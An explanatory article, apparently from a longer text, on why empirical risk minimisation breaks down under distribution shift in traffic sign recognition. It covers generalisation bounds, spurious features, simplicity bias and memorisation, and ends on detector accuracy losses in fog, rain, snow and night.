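# Why Empirical Risk Minimisation Fails under Distribution Shift in Safety-Critical Vision, and the Standard Remedies

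## What does empirical risk minimisation do, and what does it assume?

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the task of finding traffic signs in camera images and identifying their type. For example, the software must find a round sign with a red border in the image from a camera behind a car's windscreen and read the number 50 on it. Engineers now collect and label images, then run a training procedure that searches for a model that makes few mistakes on them, instead of writing the rules by hand. The usual procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Its mathematical guarantee holds for new images from the same source as the training images. If the new images come from a different source, this is called a distribution shift, and a model with a near-perfect test score may fail.

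Millions of drivers now depend on this kind of software. Intelligent speed assistance, which displays the current speed limit and alerts the driver when it changes, has been compulsory in new cars in the European Union since 2024, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers combine cameras, map data and machine learning, but the number on a real sign takes precedence over any other information in the car. It leaves the driver responsible for the speed because signs may be missing, vandalised or manipulated and the weather may be bad.

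### From camera frame to sign type

*A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, by Magnussen, Le and colleagues, describes the two steps that most systems follow. The software first searches the whole camera frame for regions that probably contain a sign. It then passes each region to a classifier, which identifies the type of sign from its shape, colour, digits and other marks.

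A classifier takes one small cropped image, scores every sign type on a fixed list, and returns the type with the highest score. An ordinary classifier must choose from the list, so it labels even a crop of a tree as some sign. A detector takes the full frame and returns any number of boxes, including none, each with a position, a type and a confidence. Detectors such as YOLO, a widely used family of networks, locate and classify objects in a single pass. A detector can also miss a sign or draw a box around something that does not apply to the road, such as the speed-limit sticker on the back of a van that Magnussen and colleagues mention.

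The theory is easiest to follow for a classifier, whose answer is either right or wrong. A detector's loss has extra terms for the position of the bounding box, but the reasoning is the same.

### Loss, risk and empirical risk

Let x be an image, y its correct label and h a model, so that h(x) is the model's answer. A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad each answer is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so misreading a speed limit of 50 as 60 gets the same loss as misreading 30 as 120. Seldin (2025), in the university textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, warns that the right loss depends on the use. For a fire alarm, he sets the loss from a missed fire at 3,000,000 Danish kroner, the price of the house, and the loss from a false alarm at 2,000.

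Neural networks usually train on a smoother substitute, because a count of errors does not change when a network's weights change very slightly. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct type. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

The risk of a model is its expected loss on examples from a stated distribution P:

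R(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P

This is the quantity that matters to a driver, and nobody can compute it, because nobody has P. What engineers have is a training set of n labelled images. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, the paper that sets out ERM in its standard form, replaces the risk with the average loss over that set, the empirical risk:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ) ]

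ERM then selects, from a set H of candidate models, the one for which this average is smallest:

ĥ = the h in H that minimises R̂(h)

If a classifier mislabels 120 of 10,000 training images, its empirical risk under the zero-one loss is 0.012, or 1.2%. For a neural network, H contains every setting of the weights, and the search adjusts the weights in small steps, each intended to lower the loss on a small batch of images. For a large network, the search may not reach the exact minimum.

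ERM is a general principle, and Vapnik points out that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it. He also gives an early result in vision, where a five-layer network trained by ERM on 9,709 digits from US postal data misclassified 5.1% of another 2,007, compared with about 2.5% for people.

### The guarantee

A low average loss on the training images proves little, because training chose the model to minimise that average. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers in the line, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. A useful guarantee must therefore hold for all the candidate models at once, so that it covers whichever one training picks. Vapnik goes further, stating that as the data grow, ERM reliably approaches the lowest achievable risk if and only if the empirical risk converges to the true risk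 across the whole set H.

For a finite set of models and a loss between 0 and 1, the guarantee is short. With probability at least 1 − d over the draw of the training set, every model h in H satisfies

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/d)) / 2n )

where |H| is the number of models and 2n, the whole denominator, is twice the number of images. Seldin proves the one-sided version, in which ln(1/d) replaces ln(2/d). Take 10,000 training images, a million candidate models and d = 0.05. Then ln|H| is 13.8, ln(2/d) is 3.7, and their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.000875. The square root is 0.0296. So with 95% probability the error rate on the training images lies within about 3 percentage points of the true error rate, for all million models together. The classifier with 1.2% training error has a true error rate of at most about 4.2%.

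The number of candidate models affects the margin only through its logarithm, so a million times as many candidates widens it only from 3 points to 4. Using four times as many images halves the margin.

The proof has three steps.

1. Fix one model before looking at the data. Its loss on each training image is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that n tosses give an average more than ε away from R(h) to 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 images and ε = 0.0296 that is about one in 20 million.
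2. Add up these chances over all models in H. The probability that at least one of them misleads by more than ε is at most |H| times as large. This is the union bound, and here it turns one in 20 million into one in 20.
3. Set the total equal to d and solve for ε.

A neural network does not fit comfortably into a finite set of models, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) acknowledges before giving the same proof. Counting the bits in its weights does make the set finite. A network with a million 32-bit weights is one of at most 2 to the power 32 million models. For 10,000 images, the formula then permits a gap of 33. The bound is true but useless, because two error rates can differ by at most 1.

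*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) presents a finer version of the bound, in which each model has a prior weight P(h), fixed before anyone looks at the data, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. This term is small for a network with a high prior weight, for instance because it has a short description, however many other models are in H. Bounds of this type are informative even for networks with billions of parameters. The simple formula is still useful for choosing among finished models, as Seldin describes. An engineer who trains 20 networks and compares them on 10,000 fresh images has |H| = 20, whatever the size of the networks, and a margin of 1.8 percentage points.

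### Where the same-distribution assumption enters

Only the first step of the proof uses probability, and it requires two properties of the data. The first is that the training images are independent of one another, without which their errors will not average out at the stated rate. Successive video frames of one sign violate this requirement, because thirty such frames carry far less information than images of thirty different signs.

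The images must also come from the distribution on which the risk is defined. The coin in the first step has bias R(h) only because each training image is a draw from P. If the car then meets images from another distribution Q, such as the same roads at night, the driver cares about the expected loss under Q, which does not appear in the derivation. The right-hand side of the formula depends only on the number of images, the number of models and d, so it is the same whether Q is night, snow or another continent. With ten million daytime images instead of 10,000, the margin shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point, but it is still a margin around the daytime error rate. A model that reads every sign correctly by day and wrongly by night satisfies the guarantee if the training distribution contains no night images. If 1% of the training images were taken at night, the same model has an average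 error of only 1%.

Seldin concludes that if new data come from a different distribution, the empirical estimates no longer represent the quantity of interest. This holds for the whole theory, including the versions for infinite sets of models. A separate test set does not help if it comes from the same source as the training set. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an anecdote about an unnamed company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. Every rendered roadside had the same texture, and the detector had come to rely on this spurious feature. Such a failure does not require unusual circumstances. The official approval test for speed assistance is also a sample. According to Autocar, the system must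 get the limit right for at least 90% of a 250-mile drive on mixed roads, and the result describes roads and conditions like those of the drive.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Without some assumption about how P and Q relate, no training method can guarantee anything about performance on Q. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which the new images look exactly like the old ones but all the labels are swapped, so the change can't be detected from unlabelled images. Theorists therefore sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed.

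In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the distribution of correct labels for any given image, P(y | x), stays the same. Night is the standard driving example. A 50 speed-limit sign lit by headlights is still a 50 sign, but its pixels differ from anything in a daytime collection.

Label shift changes how often each label occurs, P(y), but not the appearance of each class, P(x | y). The sign catalogue in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) lists a 90 km/h sign for Sweden and none for Finland. A classifier trained on Swedish roads has learned the Swedish frequencies, so in Finland it may read a distant, blurred sign as 90 when 80 is the only sensible reading. Using a classifier trained only on Finnish signs in Sweden is worse, because it cannot output 90 at all.

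Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same image can have a different correct label. The motorway sign shows no number, but in the Commission's catalogue it implies a limit for passenger cars of 130 km/h in Slovenia and Slovakia and 120 km/h in Switzerland. In Finland, Sweden and Norway, it does not imply a limit. These differences are a concept shift if the task is to predict the speed limit, but not if it is only to label the sign "motorway sign". Even a perfect view of the sign is not enough to determine the limit.

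Real journeys mix these cases. A border crossing can change the design of the signs, their frequencies and their meaning on the same day.

The three definitions describe how two distributions differ, but not who or what caused the difference. Weather, wear and geography produce natural shift. Snow, for example, covers a sign regardless of which model is used to classify it. An attacker, by contrast, chooses a change because it makes the model fail. Magnussen and colleagues report an experiment in which stickers on a stop sign led a classifier to read it as a 45 mph speed limit. For natural shift, the average loss under the new conditions is a sensible measure, since rare bad cases stay rare. Against an attacker, the relevant measure is the highest loss that a permitted change can cause, because the attacker will search for that case and can repeat it. Ordinary vandalism is closer to natural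 shift because vandals seldom intend to fool a classifier. In a survey of 97,314 signs in Utah that Magnussen and colleagues cite, almost 7% had damage, at least 22% of it deliberate.

### The German benchmark

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), the best-known dataset in this field, illustrates the same-distribution assumption. It was the basis of a competition in 2011, and Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe how they built it in *Man vs. Computer*. They filmed about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany in March, October and November 2010, and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They then discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 images of each remaining sign, which left 51,840 images in 43 classes.

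Stallkamp and colleagues split the images at random, with the same mix of classes in each part and all images of one physical sign in the same part. This prevents a model from scoring well by recognising a sign it has already seen. It also makes the test set a second sample from the same ten hours of film. The collection holds just over 1,700 different signs, which is a better count of independent examples than its 51,840 images. Using 1,700 instead of 10,000 in the worked example increases the margin from 3 points to about 7.

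The winning entry classified 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly. It was a committee of convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The best human participant reached 99.22%, and the average over 32 people was 98.84%. Even a linear classifier reached 95.68%. The committee made about 68 mistakes, and a single overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of them.

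These scores are now dated, but they were a sound measure of performance on daytime German signs in 43 common classes. Later datasets cover much more. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged public collections from many countries into TS-1M, a dataset of more than a million images in 454 categories. For their transfer tests, they replaced the random split with one that kept the whole test dataset out of training. When that dataset came from a single region, they also excluded all other images from that region.

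## Why does a model that fits its training data fail when conditions change?

The guarantee for ERM covers only the training distribution, but the lack of a guarantee elsewhere does not explain why models fail there. A driver who learned to read signs by day can usually read them at night. Networks trained by ERM often fail in such cases, for four main reasons. The training images may not determine how a model should treat new kinds of images. A spurious feature may predict the label better than the core feature does. The network may learn a spurious feature first even when the core feature would be enough. A large network can also memorise the images on which the spurious feature fails, after which learning the core feature would barely reduce the training loss. These causes often occur together but call for different remedies.

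### Missing coverage

Two networks trained only on daytime images of signs may label every training image correctly and still disagree about the same signs at night, because the training loss never penalised errors on night images. As *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out, empirical risk minimisation by definition does not determine performance outside the training distribution.

The usual name for this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a simple model of an epidemic. In the first weeks, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the duration of an infection. A β of 0.3 per day with infections of 10 days gives the same early curve as a β of 0.4 with infections of 5 days. Early case counts determine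 only the difference between β and 1/D, so many pairs of values fit them equally well, but some of these pairs give forecasts of the peak that differ by orders of magnitude.

The same group tested for this in image classification by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images. On the ordinary test set they performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. Making the images much brighter lowered the average to 60.7% but raised the standard deviation to only 0.3 points.

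Picking the best of the 50 copies on the ordinary test set would not have helped, because D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a copy's accuracy on that set and its accuracy on the corrupted images. Across models of different design and size, the two accuracies do tend to rise together. The researchers found a similar problem in a medical system that grades photographs of the retina. Two versions that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had almost the same calibration on four camera types from the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth, new type.

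A theorem from 2010 describes what it would take to rule out such surprises. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider tasks with two possible answers and a model trained on a source distribution P, such as daytime images, for use on a target distribution Q, such as night images. For every model h in the set H of candidates,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

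where R_P and R_Q are the error rates under P and Q.

ERM is designed to minimise the first term on the right, the source error, which an ordinary test set measures.

The second term is half the divergence between the two distributions, and it measures missing coverage. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on daytime images and how often they disagree on night images. If two models disagree on 1% of daytime images and 60% of night images, the term is at least 0.59. Because the term depends on H, a change in the images that doesn't affect the predictions of any model in H adds nothing to it.

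The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can achieve. If λ is large, no model in H does well on both distributions, so we cannot expect training on the source alone to produce a good model for the target. Concept shift increases λ. For example, if a model must decide whether a passenger car may drive at 130 km/h from an image showing only a motorway sign, the correct answer is yes in Slovenia and no in Switzerland, so any model must be wrong in one of them. If such images make up 4% of the data in each country, λ is at least 0.04.

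To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint model. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½ d(P, Q), by the definition of the divergence. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

An engineer can estimate the divergence without task labels. Ben-David and colleagues label every source image 0 and every target image 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Half the divergence is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two sets. Strictly, each candidate classifier must mark the images on which some pair of models in H disagrees. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the error rates add up to 1 and the divergence is 0. If it misclassifies 2% of daytime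 images as night and 4% of night images as day, half the divergence is 0.94. With a source error of 1% and a λ of 0.04, the bound on target error is then 99%.

The true error at night may be far lower than a bound this loose, so the bound does not predict failure. It is loose because a large neural network can easily distinguish day from night. H therefore contains pairs of models that agree on every daytime image and disagree on nearly every night image, and daytime labels cannot show which of the two is right. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 illustrate such disagreement in practice. Two copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 50.9% of photographs of the same types of object in ObjectNet, a test set with unusual settings and arrangements. This 26-point difference arose between networks that differ only by chance, whereas the divergence is determined by the worst pair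 in H.

### A spurious feature that predicts better

Underspecification leads to models that fail in different ways. If every copy fails in the same way, the likelier cause is that using the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data, which D'Amour and colleagues treat as a separate, structural kind of failure. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model for the training data had to use them. The marks would be absent in a clinic that used the software as part of the first examination.

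In an invented example, a classifier must distinguish 50 speed-limit signs from 80 signs, which are equally common. Many of the signs are far away, and the number alone gives the right answer 90% of the time. In the training images, most 50 signs stand in front of houses and most 80 signs in front of fields, so the background matches the label 95% of the time. Errors in the two cues are independent.

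The best rule for the training data weights each piece of evidence by its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that it is right. This is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the symbol and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the scenery. The weights add up when the two agree, but the scenery outweighs the symbol when they disagree, so the rule always gives the answer the scenery indicates.

Out of 10,000 training images, the scenery and the symbol both predict the correct label on 8,550, only the scenery does on 950, only the symbol does on 450, and neither does on 50. A rule that follows the scenery therefore makes 500 errors, and a rule that follows the symbol makes 1,000. ERM selects the scenery rule because it makes fewer training errors. The table gives the error rates of both rules on other roads.

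| Roads | Scenery agrees with label | Error, following the scenery | Error, following the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 5% | 10% |
| Scenery uninformative | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Scenery reversed | 5% | 95% | 10% |

The model's confidence becomes misleading too. When the two features agree, the model assigns its answer a probability of 99.4%, but on roads where the scenery is uninformative, that answer is right 90% of the time. When the features disagree, it assigns a probability of 68%, but its answer on those roads is right 10% of the time.

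More data of the same kind does not help. With a million images instead of 10,000, following the scenery causes 50,000 errors and following the symbol causes 100,000, so ERM picks the same rule with more certainty. But if the symbol were readable 97% of the time, perhaps because of a sharper camera, its weight would rise to 3.48 and the best rule would follow the symbol. The best rule would also follow the symbol if new images from other regions brought the agreement between scenery and label below 90%. Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation, two methods for training across environments, use such differences between regions.

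The source of the correlation affects what an engineer can do about it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduces. Waterbirds appear near water more often than other birds do, whereas a photographer's signature found only on waterbird pictures is an accident of how someone collected the images. More careful sampling can remove the signature, but even a perfect sample of the world would still show waterbirds near water.

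Some researchers object to calling such correlations spurious at all. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) argues that work on robustness too readily dismisses the background as harmful, when context often makes it possible to recognise an object. The invented example partly supports this, since the rule that follows the scenery makes half as many errors on roads like those in training. Whether to use the correlation therefore depends on where the car will drive. Discarding it wastes information if it holds there, but using it is worse than ignoring it if it does not, and the training images cannot show which is the case.

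### Training that favours the spurious feature

In many vision tasks, the core feature is enough to determine the label. A sharp image of a nearby sign shows its number clearly, so the best rule for such images can ignore the scenery. Networks often rely on the background anyway. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur investigated why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020), using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, the core feature completely determines the label, a simple linear rule can read it, and the spurious feature has only two values and usually agrees with the label. They proved that a linear classifier can still come to rely on the spurious feature, through two mechanisms that they call skews.

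The geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. A linear classifier trained for long enough on data it can separate approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that keep every training image at least a fixed margin from the boundary. Images close to the boundary require large weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to classify every image by the core feature grow with the number of images, probably because a larger set contains more hard cases.

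Suppose that the scenery agrees with the label in 9,500 images and disagrees in 500. Classifying all 10,000 by the symbol takes large weights. The max-margin classifier instead uses the scenery for the 9,500 and the symbol just enough to correct the other 500, which takes much smaller weights because the 500 include fewer hard cases. Let r be the size of the weights on the core feature, the symbol, needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. The weight on the spurious feature, the scenery, is then at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. For r = 0.04 it is at least 0.6. A typical image has a margin of about 1, and reversing its scenery subtracts twice the spurious weight, here at least 1.2, so the classification becomes wrong. For r = 0.9, as when exceptions are almost as common as ordinary cases, the spurious weight is at most about 0.11 and does little harm.

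The statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every image has about the same loss and so about the same effect on the weights. If the scenery agrees with the label in a fraction a of the images, the net push on its weight is proportional to a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. For a = 0.95 this is 0.9, so the first steps give the scenery a substantial weight. Later steps can remove it, but they are small because the losses are small by then. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that even without any geometric skew, the influence of the spurious feature relative to the core feature shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the relative influence that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

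They then looked for both effects in neural networks. To isolate the statistical skew, they made a dataset in which the spurious feature agreed with the label exactly half the time, then made a second version by repeating the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating images does not change the geometry, but the networks trained on the second version still relied more on the spurious feature, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs.

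Another experiment used photographs of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and a few tinted green, with no relation between tint and animal. When all the test images were green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label and the difference between two colour channels. To imitate a camera fault, they also added a line to one colour channel of every image. Making the line brighter at test time lowered a network's accuracy by at least 27 points. They concluded that no single mechanism explains such failures, even in simple tasks, and that one remedy may not fix them all.

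The factor 2a − 1 returns in a more recent analysis of how fast a network learns each feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, assign a strength to the spurious feature and another to the core feature. They show that early in training, the network learns the spurious feature faster if

(strength of spurious feature) × (2a − 1) > (strength of core feature)

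With a = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only 11% stronger than the core feature. With a = 0.75 it must be twice as strong, and with a = 0.5 no strength is enough. While this effect lasts, the network does worse than chance on images with misleading backgrounds. The result applies only to the first part of training in an idealised network. The condition is hard to check in practice because Fazla and Hashemi leave the two strengths as unknown quantities. They did observe the predicted order in a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. In this standard test, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

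Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most complete proof that this bias can cause shortcut learning. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of training on small random batches. In the XOR model, each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, so neither predicts the label by itself and the network must combine them. The third number is a spurious feature that equals the label in most examples. The other numbers are noise.

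LaBonte and Muthukumar followed a network with one hidden layer through the whole of training:

1. In a very short opening phase, the weights that each neuron gives to the spurious feature take on the sign that makes them useful.
2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow too, but from a much smaller start, since the push that gets them going is smaller by a factor of about √d.
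3. Once the spurious feature gives confident, correct answers on most examples, the loss on them is close to zero and so is the push to change anything. The growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature matches the label and 0% where it does not, even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if the spurious feature were absent. The core feature here is fully predictive and the network can learn it, so the failure is due to training alone.

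The proof requires the share of exceptions to be very small and to shrink towards zero as d grows. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger, constant share, the network could eventually classify both groups correctly, because errors on the exceptions reduced the spurious weights and several neurons learned the XOR rule. The network still retained the spurious feature in a separate set of neurons. This suggests that even a modest number of counterexamples can change the result, although there is still no general proof for that case.

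A case from medical imaging shows simplicity bias outside toy models. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect tumours in prostate tissue, using either ordinary colour images of stained tissue or infrared images of the same samples. The infrared images have ten channels instead of three and contain more chemical information, yet test accuracy was lower with them, at 76.4% against 83.9%. When another network converted the infrared images into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on those reached 83.2%, so the infrared images contained the information needed.

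To see what the infrared models had learned, Oh and colleagues replaced each image with its average spectrum, which removed all spatial detail, and retrained the models. Accuracy changed by less than half a point, whereas removing spatial detail from stained images lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. The infrared models had relied on the average spectrum, which is easy to use and fairly predictive, and had learned almost nothing useful about the shape of the tissue.

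### Memorising the exceptions

A model that follows the scenery still gets 5% of its training images wrong, and the loss on those images should push it towards the symbol, as eventually happened in the XOR simulations. But a large network can also reduce that loss by memorising the exceptions one by one. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The network first fits the majority using the spurious feature. The loss on those images then flattens out, which leaves little pressure to learn the core feature, and the network overfits to the few remaining images.

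*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the astronomy of Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and added small circles, called epicycles, to explain why planets sometimes seemed to move backwards. The epicycles made the predictions fit, which removed the reason to look for a better theory.

An experiment to test the idea used examples with three parts: a core feature, a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time in training, and noise specific to each example. The spurious feature was five times as large as the core feature so that the model would learn it faster. The same kind of model was then trained with and without the noise.

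Without noise, the model learned the spurious feature first and classified the majority group correctly. It could reduce the remaining errors only by using the core feature, so it shifted to that feature and did well on new examples from both the majority and the exceptions. With noise, each exception had its own accidental pattern, like the scratches and dirt on one sign. The model learned those patterns, its training loss fell to zero, and it never shifted to the core feature. It failed on new exceptions, whose patterns it had not seen.

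Bayat and colleagues proved that a linear model can classify every example in a very large training set correctly whether or not it will do well on new examples, so perfect training accuracy cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. Without noise, the model's accuracy on new examples tends to 100%. With noise in enough dimensions and a large enough spurious feature, its answer on new examples tends to be whatever the spurious feature indicates.

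They conclude that a spurious correlation does not always do harm by itself, and that the harm comes from its combination with memorisation. This is too strong as a general statement. In the invented example with the two speed limits, the model errs by relying on the scenery even without memorisation, because the symbol is less reliable. The statistical skew also does damage long before training has converged. Memorisation matters most where the core feature is reliable and the network is large enough to fit the training data without it. Memorisation also resembles the geometric skew, in which a model can easily treat a few exceptions separately.

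There is evidence of memorisation in real networks, though it explains only part of their errors. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's answer on a training image depends on having that very image in the training set. On Waterbirds, this dependence was higher for birds on the unusual background. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on each group:

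| Group in Waterbirds | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Training accuracy exceeds test accuracy by 12 to 13 points for the two unusual groups and by less than 2 for the others, as expected if the network memorised some training examples. But it misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in the training set. Most of its errors on that group therefore come from relying on the background, and memorisation hides some of them during training.

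You et al. also looked for where the network stores the exceptions. When they switched off the two or three channels with the greatest effect on the loss, training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the unusual groups but by little more than 2 on the common groups. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable when they altered these channels, which suggests the channels held information about particular training images rather than a general rule.

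### When a bias towards simple features helps

Although simplicity bias can cause failure, many researchers consider it a main reason why neural networks work at all. A large network could fit its training images in countless ways, most of which would be useless on new images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews work that links the preference for simple functions to good generalisation, including experiments in which a stronger preference improved results on images. It also gives reasons to distinguish between kinds of image task, since the bias may play a different role in each.

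The theory behind this defence is incomplete. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that classical theory proves a connection between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole set of models, but that there is no such proof for the newer explanations, which rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds. The bound with prior weights from the previous section does not supply this proof, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance, whether or not they favour simple models.

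Under distribution shift, simplicity can help or harm depending on which feature is the simple one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise by treating learning as data compression. To transmit the labels of N images, one can send a model and then correct its mistakes. The total cost in bits is

(bits to describe the model) + N × (extra bits per label)

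and their theory is that networks behave as if they minimise this sum.

In an invented example, a rule based on scenery takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.30 extra bits per label. A rule based on the symbol takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.10 extra bits per label. A third rule uses the symbol but also identifies the region from details such as lamp posts and applies what is usual there. It takes 50,000 bits and needs 0.05 extra bits per label. The scenery rule needs the fewest bits in total for up to 20,000 images, the symbol rule for 20,000 to 900,000, and the regional rule for more than that. The regional rule may fail in a region that is not in the training data.

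In the first range, the model fails because it prefers simple rules, and more data fixes the problem. At the upper end, the same preference keeps the model robust, and more data of the same kind makes it less so. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour and with small watermarks that revealed the environment. As the amount of data grew, the features the networks relied on changed in the order the theory predicts. Real driving data contain far more than three candidate rules, and nobody knows the description length of each, so nobody can yet use the theory to calculate how many images are too many.

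The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates, also affects simplicity bias. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that is popular because it trains networks faster. SGD takes larger steps in directions where the data give a strong signal, so it learns features one at a time, strongest first. Muon takes equally large steps in all the directions it changes, and learns the features at the same time.

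Dragutinović and colleagues used two optimisers, SGD and Muon, to train a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. Each image had one extra bright pixel whose position revealed the label, so the digit and the pixel were each fully predictive in training. The SGD network relied on the digit alone for much longer than the Muon network, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher. At the end of training, both networks were tested on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different labels. The SGD network followed the digit more often, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

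A second experiment tested whether the networks had found a common rule. A small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, almost as well as in steps of 2. With Muon, it learned all the training steps but could not count in steps of −2.

Earlier work had claimed the opposite, that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Muon when there are spurious features. Dragutinović and colleagues reconciled the two findings by varying the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, and SGD did better because it learned the digit first. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. An engineer would therefore need to know how strong the spurious features in the training images are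 before choosing an optimiser for robustness. Such features are easy to miss, as the hidden colour correlation in the cat and dog photographs shows.

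## How much accuracy is lost in driving and traffic-sign tests?

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video. They tested the detectors on other clear BDD100K images and on images of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC, a Swiss dataset. The detectors' scores barely fell in fog but fell by 50% to 63% at night.

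The detectors had to find cars, buses, trucks and people. Three of them, the small YOLOv8n and the larger YOLOv8m and YOLO11m, belong to the YOLO family. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and predicts all its boxes together.

The score is mAP50. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover together. Lowering the confidence cut-off finds more objects but also lets in more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as a number between 0 and 1, and mAP50 is its mean over the classes.

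### Losses by weather and type of object

The table shows each detector's mAP50 in clear weather and the percentage of that score it lost in each condition.

| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
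| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

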